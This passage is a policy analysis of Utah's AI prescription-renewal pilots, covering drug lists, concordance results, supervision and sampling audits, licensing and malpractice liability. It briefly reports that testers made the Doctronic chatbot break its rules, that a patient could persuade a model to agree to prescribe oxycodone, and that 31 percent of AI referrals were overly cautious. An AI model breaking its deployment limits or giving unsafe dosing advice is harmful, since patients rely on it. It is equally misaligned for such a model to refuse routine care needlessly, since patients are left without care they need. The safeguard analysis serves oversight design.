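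The main weakness is missing information. Suppose her doctor told her last month to stop taking alendronate and she misunderstood. The old prescription may still look active in the pharmacy data, and the software can't see the doctor's notes. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI office concedes that such gaps matter most in treating chronic disease, which the pilot covers. Her doctor might not notice the renewal either, because Doctronic doesn't alert the original prescriber, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The company updates her history in Surescripts and leaves it to her to tell the doctor.

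### The drug list

The agreement lists 192 drugs and combinations. Many treat high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes or depression, and some, such as ibuprofen and vitamin E, are available without a prescription. The list excludes injectable drugs and controlled substances. Utah clinicians reviewed it before the launch and had several riskier drugs removed.

The list still included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the steroid prednisone, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected, the AI office proposed tighter rules in May 2026. A patient on apixaban, for example, would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, get only 30 days' supply at first, and see a doctor after about 90 days. The state has since removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital,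 a sedative in some headache pills.

The changes suggest that the first review was not thorough enough. The memorandum says the list excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring, but it also requires lab results before patients can keep getting blood thinners or chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

### A doctor is still involved

Some reports give the impression that Utah has already removed doctors from prescription renewals. The headline on Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) says the state let an AI renew prescriptions "without a doctor." The state's own news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), encouraged this reading by describing Doctronic as "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills."

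The agreement actually sets out three phases:

1. A doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This was originally meant to cover the first 250 patients.
2. The software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews every one afterward. This covers the next 1,000 patients.
3. Doctors review a sample of 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

In July 2026 the company expected to fully automate renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). But on November 4, Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorizing every request. The agreement's original 12 months ended in October, so the state has apparently extended it.

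### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor looked at the case. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97 percent of the recommendations. The software sent the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor, who considered 69 percent of these referrals appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious.

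| Out of every 100 requests | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 72 |
| The first doctor agreed with the recommendation | 66 |
| The first or second doctor agreed with it | 70 |
| The AI sent the case to a doctor | 28 |
| The doctor agreed that the case needed one | 19 |
| The doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 9 |

The doctors worked with Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. Without that number, nobody can calculate how much chance might have affected the percentages.

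The 91 percent figure is the better guide of the two headline figures. A second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Second doctors might have questioned some of the approvals if they had checked those too. The AI office says in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a fairer comparison, and an outside evaluation that the state has begun could test the office's claim.

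Concordance, the share of cases in which the AI and the reviewing clinician agree, also depends on how easy the cases are. If doctors would approve most requests, a program that approves everything will have high concordance. On these figures, such a program would have agreed with the first doctors about three-quarters of the time. Doctronic's software agreed about 85 percent of the time, counting its decisions to send cases to a doctor. That is a real improvement, but a smaller one than it appears from the 97 percent figure.

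A high concordance rate can also include mistakes that the software and the doctor share, because the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had collected. In the alendronate example, the reviewing doctor would see a stable patient with an active prescription and no complaints, and would probably agree with the AI. The case would count as concordant, and the woman would keep taking a drug that her own doctor had stopped.

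Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent care telehealth visits. The treatment plans matched in 99.2 percent of the visits, but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81 percent. Deseret News (2026) reported the treatment figure when the state announced the pilot. The study did not test the renewal process, so its results should not be combined with the pilot's.

About three months after the launch, the AI office said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In its update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office said the disagreements between the software and doctors carried minor to moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found ways to make the chatbot break its rules, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The lack of reported incidents is only mildly reassuring,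 because doctors are checking every renewal and the original prescriber may not know that a renewal took place.

The office also said it had no strong evidence of benefits yet. People had told it they liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages. The state wants to measure whether faster renewals lead people to take their medicine more reliably, but it had scheduled most of that work for later phases.

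### How much can 250 renewals prove?

The original plan would have let the whole 192-entry drug list advance to the second phase after 250 patients, little more than one patient per drug. The state now requires 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medications, and the AI office must still approve each group's advance.

If doctors review 250 renewals in one group and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent (three divided by 250) at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, about 120 of every 10,000 renewals in the group would contain a serious error. If doctors then found no serious error in 1,000 second-phase reviews, the upper limit for those cases would be about 0.3 percent, or 30 in 10,000, but by then the patients in that phase would already have received their drugs.

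The calculation counts every renewal as a separate test. Doctronic says many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people. The drugs within a group also differ. The agreement's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban. If the state uses those classes as its groups, easy aspirin renewals could help apixaban advance. A separate minimum for each high-risk drug would prevent this.

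An error rate below 1.2 percent is probably good enough for a drug like vitamin E, but it isn't good enough for a blood thinner, because too much can cause a fatal hemorrhage and a missed renewal can lead to a stroke.

### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office and strongly recommended suspending the program immediately. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also disputed that renewals are routine, because a doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the treatment still works. Patients who keep refilling a drug without that assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

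The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), it pointed out that a physician was already reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to help evaluate the data and future proposals. It also objected that the 11 of 14 board members who signed the letter had acted outside a public meeting.

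The board answered the procedural complaint on May 21 by ratifying the letter in public. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the vote was unanimous, even though two of the members present had not signed the letter. Alan Smith, the board's chair, raised the problem of patients who leave out part of their medical history, by accident or on purpose.

Other groups supported the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued that the state could not safely treat renewal as a low-risk administrative task. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

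The state had the better argument against an immediate suspension. As long as a doctor approved each renewal, stopping the pilot would have protected few patients and ended data collection. But the board was right that the state should have consulted it. The state had signed the agreement in October, more than two months before the public announcement, so it had time to ask. The later changes to the drug list also suggest that earlier consultation would have improved the pilot.

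Whether AI renewals are too risky depends on what patients would get without them. The AI office argues in its memorandum that busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency refill from their own records. It also cites an estimate that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A patient who runs out of blood pressure pills may be better off with an imperfect check than with no pills. But the pilot doesn't randomly assign patients to the software or to ordinary care, so it can't show which is better for them.

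The memorandum discussed requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record or arrange a free video visit with a doctor before any renewal. It recommended a weaker rule, under which the company offers both and patients may decline. This keeps the service open to people without a regular doctor. But the woman on alendronate could decline too, and the right decision in her case might depend on the note that nobody retrieved.

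Since the dispute, the state and the medical board have set up a joint working group. New applicants will also need clinical and technical vetting by outside evaluators.

### From refills to first prescriptions

Utah's second prescribing pilot, with Legion Health, is narrower than Doctronic's. Its AI renews drugs such as antidepressants but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. It must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

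This agreement also sets numerical standards. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests, reviewed in advance, and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, reviewed afterward. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. The signed Doctronic agreement includes a measure of how often doctors and the AI agree but sets no minimum. Doctronic's early results, even at 97 percent, would not have met Legion's standard.

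In October 2026 Utah approved an AI app from Nolla Health that can issue initial prescriptions. The app examines photographs of an adult's face and can prescribe pre-approved creams and gels for acne that isn't severe. It costs from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 500 daily after they are issued, and then check a weekly sample. The company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of the app's recommendations.

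Even if 100 cases produced no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. That risk is easier to accept for acne cream than for heart drugs, because most mistakes with the cream would cause irritation or wasted money. The greater danger is probably a wrong diagnosis, such as mistaking another skin disease for acne.

August AI, a health companion app, also has approval to renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness has approval to design pelvic floor exercise programs. Neither had started by early October. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the state's experiment by then.

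The law professor Michelle Mello warned of this kind of growth in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She thinks most of Doctronic's drugs are low risk, but says approving one use of AI in health care quickly leads to many more. Utah requires a separate agreement for each company, which slows the process. Still, it approved AI to write initial prescriptions before Doctronic had renewed any prescription without a doctor's approval, so the expansion was not based on evidence about unsupervised prescribing.

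### How much of a license did Utah create?

Eric Bressman, who co-wrote the proposal for a digital licensing board, told the Associated Press that the state had in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. Utah reproduced some parts of a license much better than others.

| Part of a license | What Utah has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Clinicians review the company's plan | A required exam |
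| Scope of practice | A fixed list of drugs and tasks | Very little |
| Supervision | Doctors check every case, then a sample | Reviewers independent of the company |
| Duty of care | Patients can sue, and companies must have insurance or insure themselves | Court rulings on who is liable |
| Discipline | The state can end a pilot at any time | A medical board with power to act, and alerts to other states |

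Utah's approach is strongest in limiting scope. Nolla's agreement, for example, covers only one skin condition. The weakest part is admission, because Utah relied on expert review of a plan and the company's own research instead of a test that other companies would also have to pass.

Utah may eventually go further, since its slides for the medical board list "physician licensure" as one of four possible long-term models for overseeing AI. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training, the state would monitor a digital residency, and the licensing division would handle enforcement. In the same slides, the state asks the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, so Utah may have many more AI services to supervise before it chooses a model.

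For now, Utah can end a company's AI pilot for any reason, whereas it needs a reason and a fair process to revoke a physician's license. The state can therefore act quickly if the software starts making dangerous mistakes. But patients who depend on the service could lose it just as quickly, and some may have no doctor to renew their prescriptions.

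## Can limits on scope and human supervision work for software?

Utah limits its prescribing software to a list of tasks and has doctors check its decisions. States have long used the same two controls, scope of practice and supervision, for clinicians with less training than physicians.

### Nurse practitioners and physician assistants

A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with a graduate degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. A physician assistant usually trains for two to three years in general medicine and can do much of the same work. More than half of the states let nurse practitioners work without an agreement with a physician, though some of them require a period of supervised practice first. The rest require a written agreement. Most states still tie physician assistants to a physician in some way.

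Texas is one of the stricter states. A doctor who delegates prescribing there must sign an agreement that lists the types of drugs the other clinician may or may not prescribe, specifies when that clinician must consult the doctor or refer a patient, and includes a plan for emergencies. The two must meet periodically and review charts, although they decide how many charts to review. A doctor can generally have such agreements with no more than the equivalent of seven full-time clinicians, with exceptions for hospitals and practices in underserved areas.

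Tennessee's rules have long required a doctor to review 20 percent of a nurse practitioner's charts every 30 days, as well as certain riskier cases, such as those in which the nurse prescribed a controlled drug or departed from the agreed protocol.

These rules rely heavily on the supervised clinician's own judgment. If a patient at a diabetes clinic mentions chest pain, the nurse practitioner knows she needs help, and she could lose her license for not getting it. The Texas cap also relies on the limits of a human working day. If each clinician sees 20 patients a day, a doctor supervising seven of them answers for about 140 visits a day. A single AI service could handle thousands, so a cap for software would have to count decisions instead of supervised clinicians.

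### The Cicero Institute's table

The Cicero Institute's model bill sorts clinical AI by how much the software does and how dangerous the patient's condition is. It defines four roles:

- Informational AI provides information without suggesting a clinical action.
- Advisory AI uses a patient's data to suggest a diagnosis or treatment, but the patient or clinician decides what to do.
- Supervised autonomous AI carries out a decision while a licensed clinician keeps the ability to intervene.
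- Fully autonomous AI diagnoses, treats, triages or prescribes without a human involved in each case.

| Patient's condition | Informational | Advisory | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No license | No license | License only if it orders drugs, tests or devices | License |
| Chronic or non-critical | No license | No license | License | License |
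| Critical or time-sensitive | No license | License if people rely on it in place of clinical judgment | License | License |

Software needs a license to send a statin renewal to a pharmacy, but not to tell a patient that she is probably due for one and should call her clinic. Statins lower cholesterol to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Whether a renewal counts as prevention or as treatment of a chronic condition is debatable, but ordering a drug requires a license either way.

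A new rash is usually non-critical, so without a license a chatbot could say that it looks like ringworm and suggest a cream. It would need a license to prescribe the cream. But a patient who has a rash with a fever and purple spots that don't fade under pressure belongs in the bottom row, because these can be signs of meningococcal disease, which can kill within a day.

The bill classifies a condition by how the patient presents and what information is "reasonably available at the time," not by the eventual diagnosis. This is fair to a clinician who could not have known better, but more troubling for software, because the software decides what to ask. If a chatbot never asks about fever, a patient with a rash and a fever would appear to have only an ordinary rash. A court could hold that information about the fever was reasonably available because one question would have revealed it, but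 the bill doesn't specify this.

Chest pain belongs in the bottom row until someone has ruled out a heart attack. A web page listing the warning signs needs no license, but a chatbot that tells a particular man his pain sounds like heartburn probably does if he could reasonably rely on it instead of asking a clinician. The bill considers how people reasonably use a product as well as what its developer intended, so it may still cover a chatbot that was never meant for emergencies. If the software alone decides whether to send an ambulance, it is fully autonomous.

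A licensed company's scope depends largely on its own application. An act is within scope if it fits the license, the standard of care, and the "validated technical specifications" and intended use that the company submitted. The state can restrict a new company to certain diseases, places or numbers of patients, but the limits on place and number don't apply to consenting patients with a physician's referral or attestation that they meet one of several conditions, such as living in an area with a shortage of health professionals. Many rural areas qualify, so a cap on patient numbers might restrict a rural service very little.

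### Building the limits into the product

A general model licensed only to renew statin prescriptions can still discuss chest pain, divorce or the dose of any other drug. The company or clinic that deploys the model has to build the limits around it, and can do so in three main ways.

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot that only renews statins. A filter, often a smaller model or a set of rules, checks each message before the main model receives it and each answer before the patient sees it. The filter might block a question about sleeping pills or an answer that recommends a new dose.

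A narrow tool restricts what the model can do outside the conversation. The model has to prescribe through a function that accepts only drugs on the clinic's list and copies the dose from the current prescription, rather than write the prescription in its own words. An escalation rule passes the patient to a person when a worrying symptom comes up, such as chest pain, or muscle pain with dark urine, which can indicate a rare but dangerous side effect of statins.

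Narrow tools are the most dependable of these safeguards because ordinary code enforces their limits. A patient might persuade the model to agree to prescribe oxycodone, but the tool has no oxycodone option, so the pharmacy receives nothing. This may partly explain why Utah judged Doctronic's service safe for ordinary users even though testers had made the chatbot break its rules.

But a narrow tool doesn't control what the model tells the patient. The model could advise her to take one tablet in the morning and another at night, which doubles her dose without changing the prescription. Only a filter that could interpret the sentence would catch that. Escalation rules have a similar weakness, since a patient who complains of heartburn whenever he climbs the stairs may be describing heart disease.

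### Do the limits hold?

Medical disclaimers are a weak kind of limit, but researchers have tracked them across several generations of models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to each model three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer said something like "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice." The share of answers with one fell from 26.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, to 0.97 percent for the 2025 models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which gave none.

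The decline may be less harmful than it sounds. The study didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, although such advice is probably more useful than a reminder that the chatbot is an AI. It also tested the models through developers' interfaces, so it may have missed warnings shown in the consumer apps. It did not test whether disclaimers change what patients do. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in only 0.3 percent of its answers about drug safety, where a warning might have been most useful.

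The study's figure for medical images is less reliable because it is hard to reconcile with another of the study's results. Sharma and colleagues report that disclaimers fell to 1.05 percent in 2025, but they also report rates between 26 and 69 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of that year's four models.

A model's cautious behavior can disappear between versions without any announcement, so a licensing board should give little weight to limits that exist only in that behavior. It should prefer limits in the surrounding code, which the deployer controls and an inspector can read.

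Escalation is harder to put into code because the software must first recognize the emergency. In recent tests, chatbots underestimated about 6 percent of psychiatric emergencies, while one health product underestimated half of all emergencies. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study of 21 models that helps explain the difficulty. The models were getting better at diagnosis when they had complete information but still did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing. Escalation decisions often come early in a conversation, when the patient has said only, for example, that his chest feels tight.

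A deployer can make the rule more sensitive, but false alarms then take up the staff's time. Suppose 10,000 people call a hospital's telephone line and 50 of them are having a heart attack. A rule that catches 95 percent of the heart attacks and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other callers would send about 1,040 people to a nurse, of whom only about 48 would be having a heart attack. That may be worthwhile to catch 48 emergencies, but the nurse has to stay alert through more than 20 false alarms for each real one. Hospitals have had this problem with older software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that about 88 percent of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in the Michigan study were false.

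### Do doctors improve on the software?

Supervision assumes that a doctor and an AI system together make fewer mistakes than the AI alone. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect.

In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with GPT-4 and half with only their usual reference sources. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have gained so little from it because they dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test that explanation. The trial also used written cases, in which someone had already collected the relevant facts.

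AI has helped doctors much more with medical images. A Swedish trial assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44 percent fewer scans to read. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a doctor can check its output easily. A radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked, but checking a complicated diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one.

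The Swedish trial supports giving AI to radiologists, but it can't show that a radiologist improves on the AI, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. Studies of human supervision need an AI-only group, and most trials of AI as an assistant don't have one.

If Sánchez is right that supervision depends on how easily the work can be checked, a doctor could supervise statin renewals well, since she can compare the drug, the dose and the latest lab results in a minute or two. She would be worse at supervising the diagnosis of a rash she has not seen, unless she took the patient's history again.

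### Following bad advice

A supervisor is useful only if she notices when the software is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

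No patient's care depended on these ratings, and the error rate was far higher than a hospital would tolerate, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary practice. But a lower error rate might make the problem worse, because a doctor who has seen 500 correct answers in a row has less reason to suspect the next one.

AI can also mislead doctors by missing something. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening specialists read scans with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them.

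Training may not be enough to solve this. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received a language model's advice on six cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

Some of this problem arises with any advice, whether from a person or a machine. In one experiment, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. A medical resident's supervisor faces the same risk, but she also examines some of the patients and learns over several years which mistakes that resident tends to make. An AI service's supervisor may see only the software's summary, and an update can suddenly change which mistakes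 the software tends to make.

### Do supervisors lose their skill?

A doctor who mostly approves an AI system's decisions gets less practice at making her own. The best-known evidence that this can affect performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced AI that marks possible growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of procedures before the introduction and 22.4 percent after it. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

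A more recent study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
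| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. Their results don't rule out a modest loss of skill. AI had also made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while they used it, so they had little reason to depend on it. Together, the two studies make a loss of skill plausible but far from certain.

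Neither study looked at supervisors. A doctor who reviews statin renewals all day may go months without deciding on one from scratch, which is a bigger change than using AI during a colonoscopy. Any loss of skill would matter most when the software fails and the clinic needs her to take over. A state could reduce the risk by requiring supervisors to keep treating some patients without AI. Sánchez proposes regularly measuring how well doctors perform without AI and how often they disagree with it, though nobody has yet shown that doing so makes patients safer.

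### Should a physician have to review every decision?

In an August 2026 JAMA essay, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued that requiring physicians to correct AI will probably make care worse as the technology improves. Emanuel also co-wrote the proposal for a federal AI licensing office. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their evidence, including a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. When people alone outperformed AI, the combination did even better, but adding a person made the results worse when AI alone outperformed people.

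Emanuel explained the reasoning in an interview (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). He said that if an AI system is right 99.9 percent of the time, doctors who correct it "can also introduce errors." Suppose the system makes 10 errors in 10,000 renewals, and the supervising doctor catches five of them but wrongly changes one in every 200 correct decisions. She adds about 50 errors, so patients end up with about 55 instead of 10. She would do more good than harm only if she wrongly changed fewer than about one correct decision in 2,000.

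The main weakness of this arithmetic is that it counts every error equally. If the doctor wrongly holds a statin renewal to ask for a lab result, the patient may wait a few days, but if she stops a renewal that would have caused a dangerous interaction, she may save a life. Fifty short delays could be worth accepting to prevent five serious injuries. A supervisor who can only pause a decision and ask for more information therefore does less damage than one who can replace it with her own, though even a pause can be dangerous for a patient with chest pain.

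The argument also depends on the AI being better than doctors at the task. The essay's other evidence includes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 difficult cases. In a subset of those cases, 20 physicians did so 15.9 percent of the time. Those figures show great ability at solving written cases, but there are few results from real patients. One comes from a 2023 trial of a much narrower task than diagnosis, adjusting insulin. People with type 2 diabetes reached the right dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

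The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, and the cardiologist Eric Topol responded that AI's superiority over doctors "remains unproven," Southwick reported. Two of its authors also have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

Researchers whose own results favor AI have been more cautious. Adam Rodman worked on a study in which OpenAI's o1-preview model outperformed physicians on some common reasoning tasks, according to JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals. In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Rodman says the results do not support companies that want to remove doctors or minimize their supervision. An editorial, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), says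 such studies isolate reasoning, much as licensing exams do, and don't cover the full range of a doctor's work.

The AMA argues for physician oversight mainly on the grounds that physicians bear responsibility for their patients and know them. When the AMA adopted its June policies, its chief executive, John Whyte, said patients deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs." Under the AMA's August framework, which Southwick quotes, physicians are responsible for balancing competing risks according to each patient's circumstances and goals. An 85-year-old who takes 11 drugs may reasonably want to stop her statin, and software that checks only whether a renewal is safe would not account for that preference.

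This is a good argument for having a doctor who knows the patient, but a weaker one for requiring a doctor to approve each decision, because the reviewer at an online service has usually never met the patient. The AMA's case also doesn't address the evidence that doctors follow wrong advice and override right advice. Even supporters of oversight disagree about what it requires. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), which wrote the August framework with the AMA, describes "active disagreement" in medicine, law and policy about which tasks only physicians should lead.

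The two sides also tend to argue from different tasks. Owens reported that Whyte asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Chest pain is one of the hardest cases for AI, because the patient needs an examination and tests, and a mistake can kill him within hours. Statin renewals are among the easiest. A state could reasonably require a doctor to approve every renewal at first, and drop the requirement once the software had handled real renewals at least as well alone as with a doctor. It should require much stronger evidence before doing the same for chest pain.

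The AMA wants an audit of the AI tools that insurers use to review claims after any significant change to the model. A state could apply the same rule to treatment software and bring back full review for a while after each major update, which would help under either approach.

### What a 5 percent sample finds

When a state stops requiring a doctor to approve every decision, it usually has doctors check a sample instead, as Utah plans to do in the last phase of its Doctronic pilot. Random sampling measures common errors well but often misses rare ones.

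Suppose a service handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes one harmful error per 1,000, or 10 a month. Doctors review a random 5 percent, or 500. Each harmful renewal has a 95 percent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 10 are left out is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, and the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 40 percent. If the reviewers recognize half of the harmful cases they see, the chance that they find at least one drops to about 22 percent.

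A month in which the reviewing doctors find no harmful errors is therefore weak evidence that the service is safe. If an update doubled the number of harmful errors to 20, the sample would still miss all of them about 36 percent of the time. Doctors would have to review about 26 percent of renewals to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the original 10 errors, which is somewhat more than Tennessee requires for a nurse practitioner's charts.

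Choosing the cases more carefully would be cheaper. Suppose 1,000 of the month's renewals have some warning sign, such as a new drug that interacts with the old one or a long gap since the patient last saw a doctor, and that seven of the 10 harmful errors are among them. If doctors review 400 of these and 100 chosen at random from the whole month, they still read only 500 cases, but the chance of including a harmful one rises to at least 97 percent. The random cases remain necessary because nobody can list every warning sign in advance. The company would also have to show that its warning signs are present in most errors, which it could do while doctors are still reviewing everything.

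Even a well-chosen sample mainly protects future patients. By the time a doctor reads the case, the patient may already have taken the drug.

### A supervisor who gets the blame

A company may want a human supervisor so that there is someone to blame if something goes wrong, rather than to catch errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, even though the operator barely controlled it.

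In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The company had prevented the car from braking hard by itself in an emergency while the computer was driving, and had cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one. Although the driver neglected her job, Uber had designed it in a way that most people would find hard to do well for hours at a time.

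A doctor who supervises an AI service could end up in a similar position. The Cicero bill defines supervision as little more than a licensed clinician's ability to intervene. It sets no minimum share of cases to review and no maximum number of cases per supervisor. The state could add such limits by rule, but probably only with the support of two-thirds of the advisory board. The bill protects a company's medical director from automatic liability for the software's output, but it is less clear about the liability of the clinician who supervises individual decisions.

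Holding a supervisor responsible is fair only if she has enough time, the right information and the power to stop the system. Time is the easiest of these to check. A doctor who works 160 hours a month and has to approve 10,000 renewals in that time has less than a minute for each. If each review took five minutes, the service would need more than five full-time doctors. A state could cap reviews per hour and check the software's logs for doctors who approve cases faster than anyone could read them.

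The supervisor also needs information from sources other than the software, such as the notes of the doctor who first prescribed the drug. For some cases, she should decide before she sees the AI's answer, so it can't influence her. The state could also add invented cases with known errors to her queue, as airport security agencies test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. If supervisors caught only a third of these errors, the state would know that their approval was weak evidence that the AI's answer was right.

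A supervising doctor must be able to stop more than the case on her screen. If she notices that the software has misread three weekly doses in one morning, she should be able to halt all renewals of that drug until someone finds the cause. She is unlikely to use that power if the company pays her per approval or can dismiss her for causing delays. Utah's reviewers work with the company whose software they check, so a state that wants independent supervision would have to arrange reviewers' pay differently.

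These conditions cost money, and some services would no longer be worth running. A company that can't meet them could still apply for a license for its software to work without a supervisor. The state would then judge the software on its own record, and under the Cicero bill each patient would have to acknowledge that the service "does not include routine human clinical oversight."

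## What duty of care would a licensed AI service owe, and who would pay?

A patient who agrees to be treated by software without human supervision still expects competent treatment, and he can sue if the software injures him. But American courts apply one set of rules to careless treatment and another to defective products, and neither clearly covers a mistake by an autonomous service.

### A missed bleed

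Suppose a 74-year-old man takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because an irregular heartbeat raises his risk of a stroke. He has started taking ibuprofen every day for a sore knee, which makes bleeding more likely. For a week his stools have been black, a sign that his stomach may already be bleeding. A licensed AI service asks whether a doctor has prescribed him anything new, and he truthfully says no. It doesn't ask about over-the-counter painkillers or signs of bleeding before renewing the apixaban for 90 days. Two days later he collapses from blood loss and spends two weeks in the hospital.

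To win a malpractice suit, the man would have to prove four things:

- Duty means that the defendant owed him reasonable care, which usually requires a provider-patient relationship. The company may argue that it sold him software and never became his provider.
- Breach means that the defendant fell below the standard of care. An expert could testify that a reasonable clinician asks patients on apixaban about bleeding and painkillers.
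- Causation means that he would probably have avoided the injury if the defendant had been careful. Some patients bleed on apixaban whatever anyone does (about 2 percent a year had a major bleed in the drug's main trial). The black stools help him here, because the right question would have revealed the problem two days before he collapsed.
- Harm means an injury that a court can compensate, such as his hospital bills and his pain.

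Breach is the hardest element to apply to software. Negligence is a failure by a person or a company to take care, so the plaintiff has to show that a person or company behind the program was careless. If the company forgot to include a question about bleeding, it was careless. But suppose the company had instructed the model to include the question, tested it thoroughly, and seen it do so in 50,000 earlier renewals before it omitted the question once. A doctor who skipped the question would have been careless, but it is much less clear that anyone at the company was.

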